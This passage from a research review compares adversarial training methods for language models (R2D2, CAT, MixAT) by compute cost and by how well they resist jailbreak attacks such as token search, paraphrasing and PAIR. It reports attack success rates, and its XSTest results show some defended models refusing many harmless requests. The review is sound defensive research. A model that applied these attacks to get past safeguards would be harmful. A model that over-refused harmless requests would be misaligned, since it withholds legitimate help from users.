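| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

An R2D2 update took 490 times as long, but its batch was four times as large. Per example, the ratio is 122, close to the 128.5 expected from the number of passes. The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation matches the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's. The ratio of R2D2's total to CAT's is 708, probably because CAT attacks only a small part of each batch.

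At the measured speed, 2,000 R2D2 updates would take 871 hours if every example were attacked at every update. R2D2 refreshes its attacks only occasionally, which cuts the total number of passes to about an eighth and the time to about 109 hours. This agrees with the figure of over 100 GPU-hours in *MixAT* (2025). CAT would take about 42 minutes and CAPO about 19. The full set of experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues still used at least 1,904 GPU-hours.

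Other token-search methods also save time by reusing attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes adversarial training of text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters. Each round adds only 200 new attacked examples to a pool, then draws 1,000 training examples from the pool and clean data. Many of the attacks were therefore generated against earlier versions of the model.

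Xhonneux and colleagues also found that fine-tuning without attacks did not make the models robust, so the attacks were essential. Using one attack step instead of ten gave similar robustness but made the models slightly less useful. It would reduce computation much further.

### Is the cheaper training as robust?

*MixAT* tested these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open language model. The worst-case column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the attacks worked. The last column gives the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Higher XSTest scores are better.

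| Training method | Worst case | Token search | Paraphrasing | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 70.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with token search | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped the kind of attack it had trained on but few paraphrases. CAT did slightly better in the worst case with a tiny fraction of the computation. MixAT rewrites some prompts with a paraphrasing attack that needs little computation, then perturbs the embeddings of the result. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that its running time is comparable to CAT's. Adding token search made training take eight times as much computation and halved the worst-case attack success rate, but the model refused more harmless requests.

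These percentages are based on few prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40, and the scores in *MixAT* move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it used 40 too. The two papers also report opposite results on which model better resists PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Xhonneux and colleagues measured success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT.

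Newer work tries to explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks that use real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, for a simplified linear transformer, a bound on the error under token attacks falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. It also proposes a variant of CAT and tests it on six language models against six attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* is another attempt to make adversarial training more efficient.

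### What has been retested on batch size and precision?

There seems to be no controlled comparison of batch sizes for adversarially trained transformers. R2D2 and CAT used different batch sizes, but they also differed in attack, data and number of updates. Layerwise learning rates are equally untested for these models.

The best support for linear scaling comes from ordinary training. *Scaling Language Image Pre Training* (2023) reports that the rule removed the need to search for a new learning rate when the batch size of CLIP-style models changed. Rebuffi and colleagues' choice of linear scaling at a batch size of 4,096 is therefore reasonable, but nobody has checked whether it preserves robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy.

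Evidence for BF16 also comes from ordinary training. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023), large CLIP models trained with FP16 began to produce loss spikes and invalid numbers halfway through their runs. Extra normalization layers and restarts from earlier checkpoints did not help, but switching to BF16 or 32-bit arithmetic did. BF16 doesn't always save much time. In *Scaling Language Image Pre Training*, it was only about 1.1 times as fast as the 32-bit default on TPUs.

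Neither study attacked its models during training, so neither tested whether low precision weakens an attack on a transformer. Xhonneux and colleagues added another untested step with language models by storing the weights in 4 bits in every training run and training only small added matrices. Their models still became more robust, but the effect of the rounding is unknown because there was no 16-bit run for comparison. *MixAT* comes closest to a precision test on these models, as it examines how 4-bit storage and added matrices affect training and testing.
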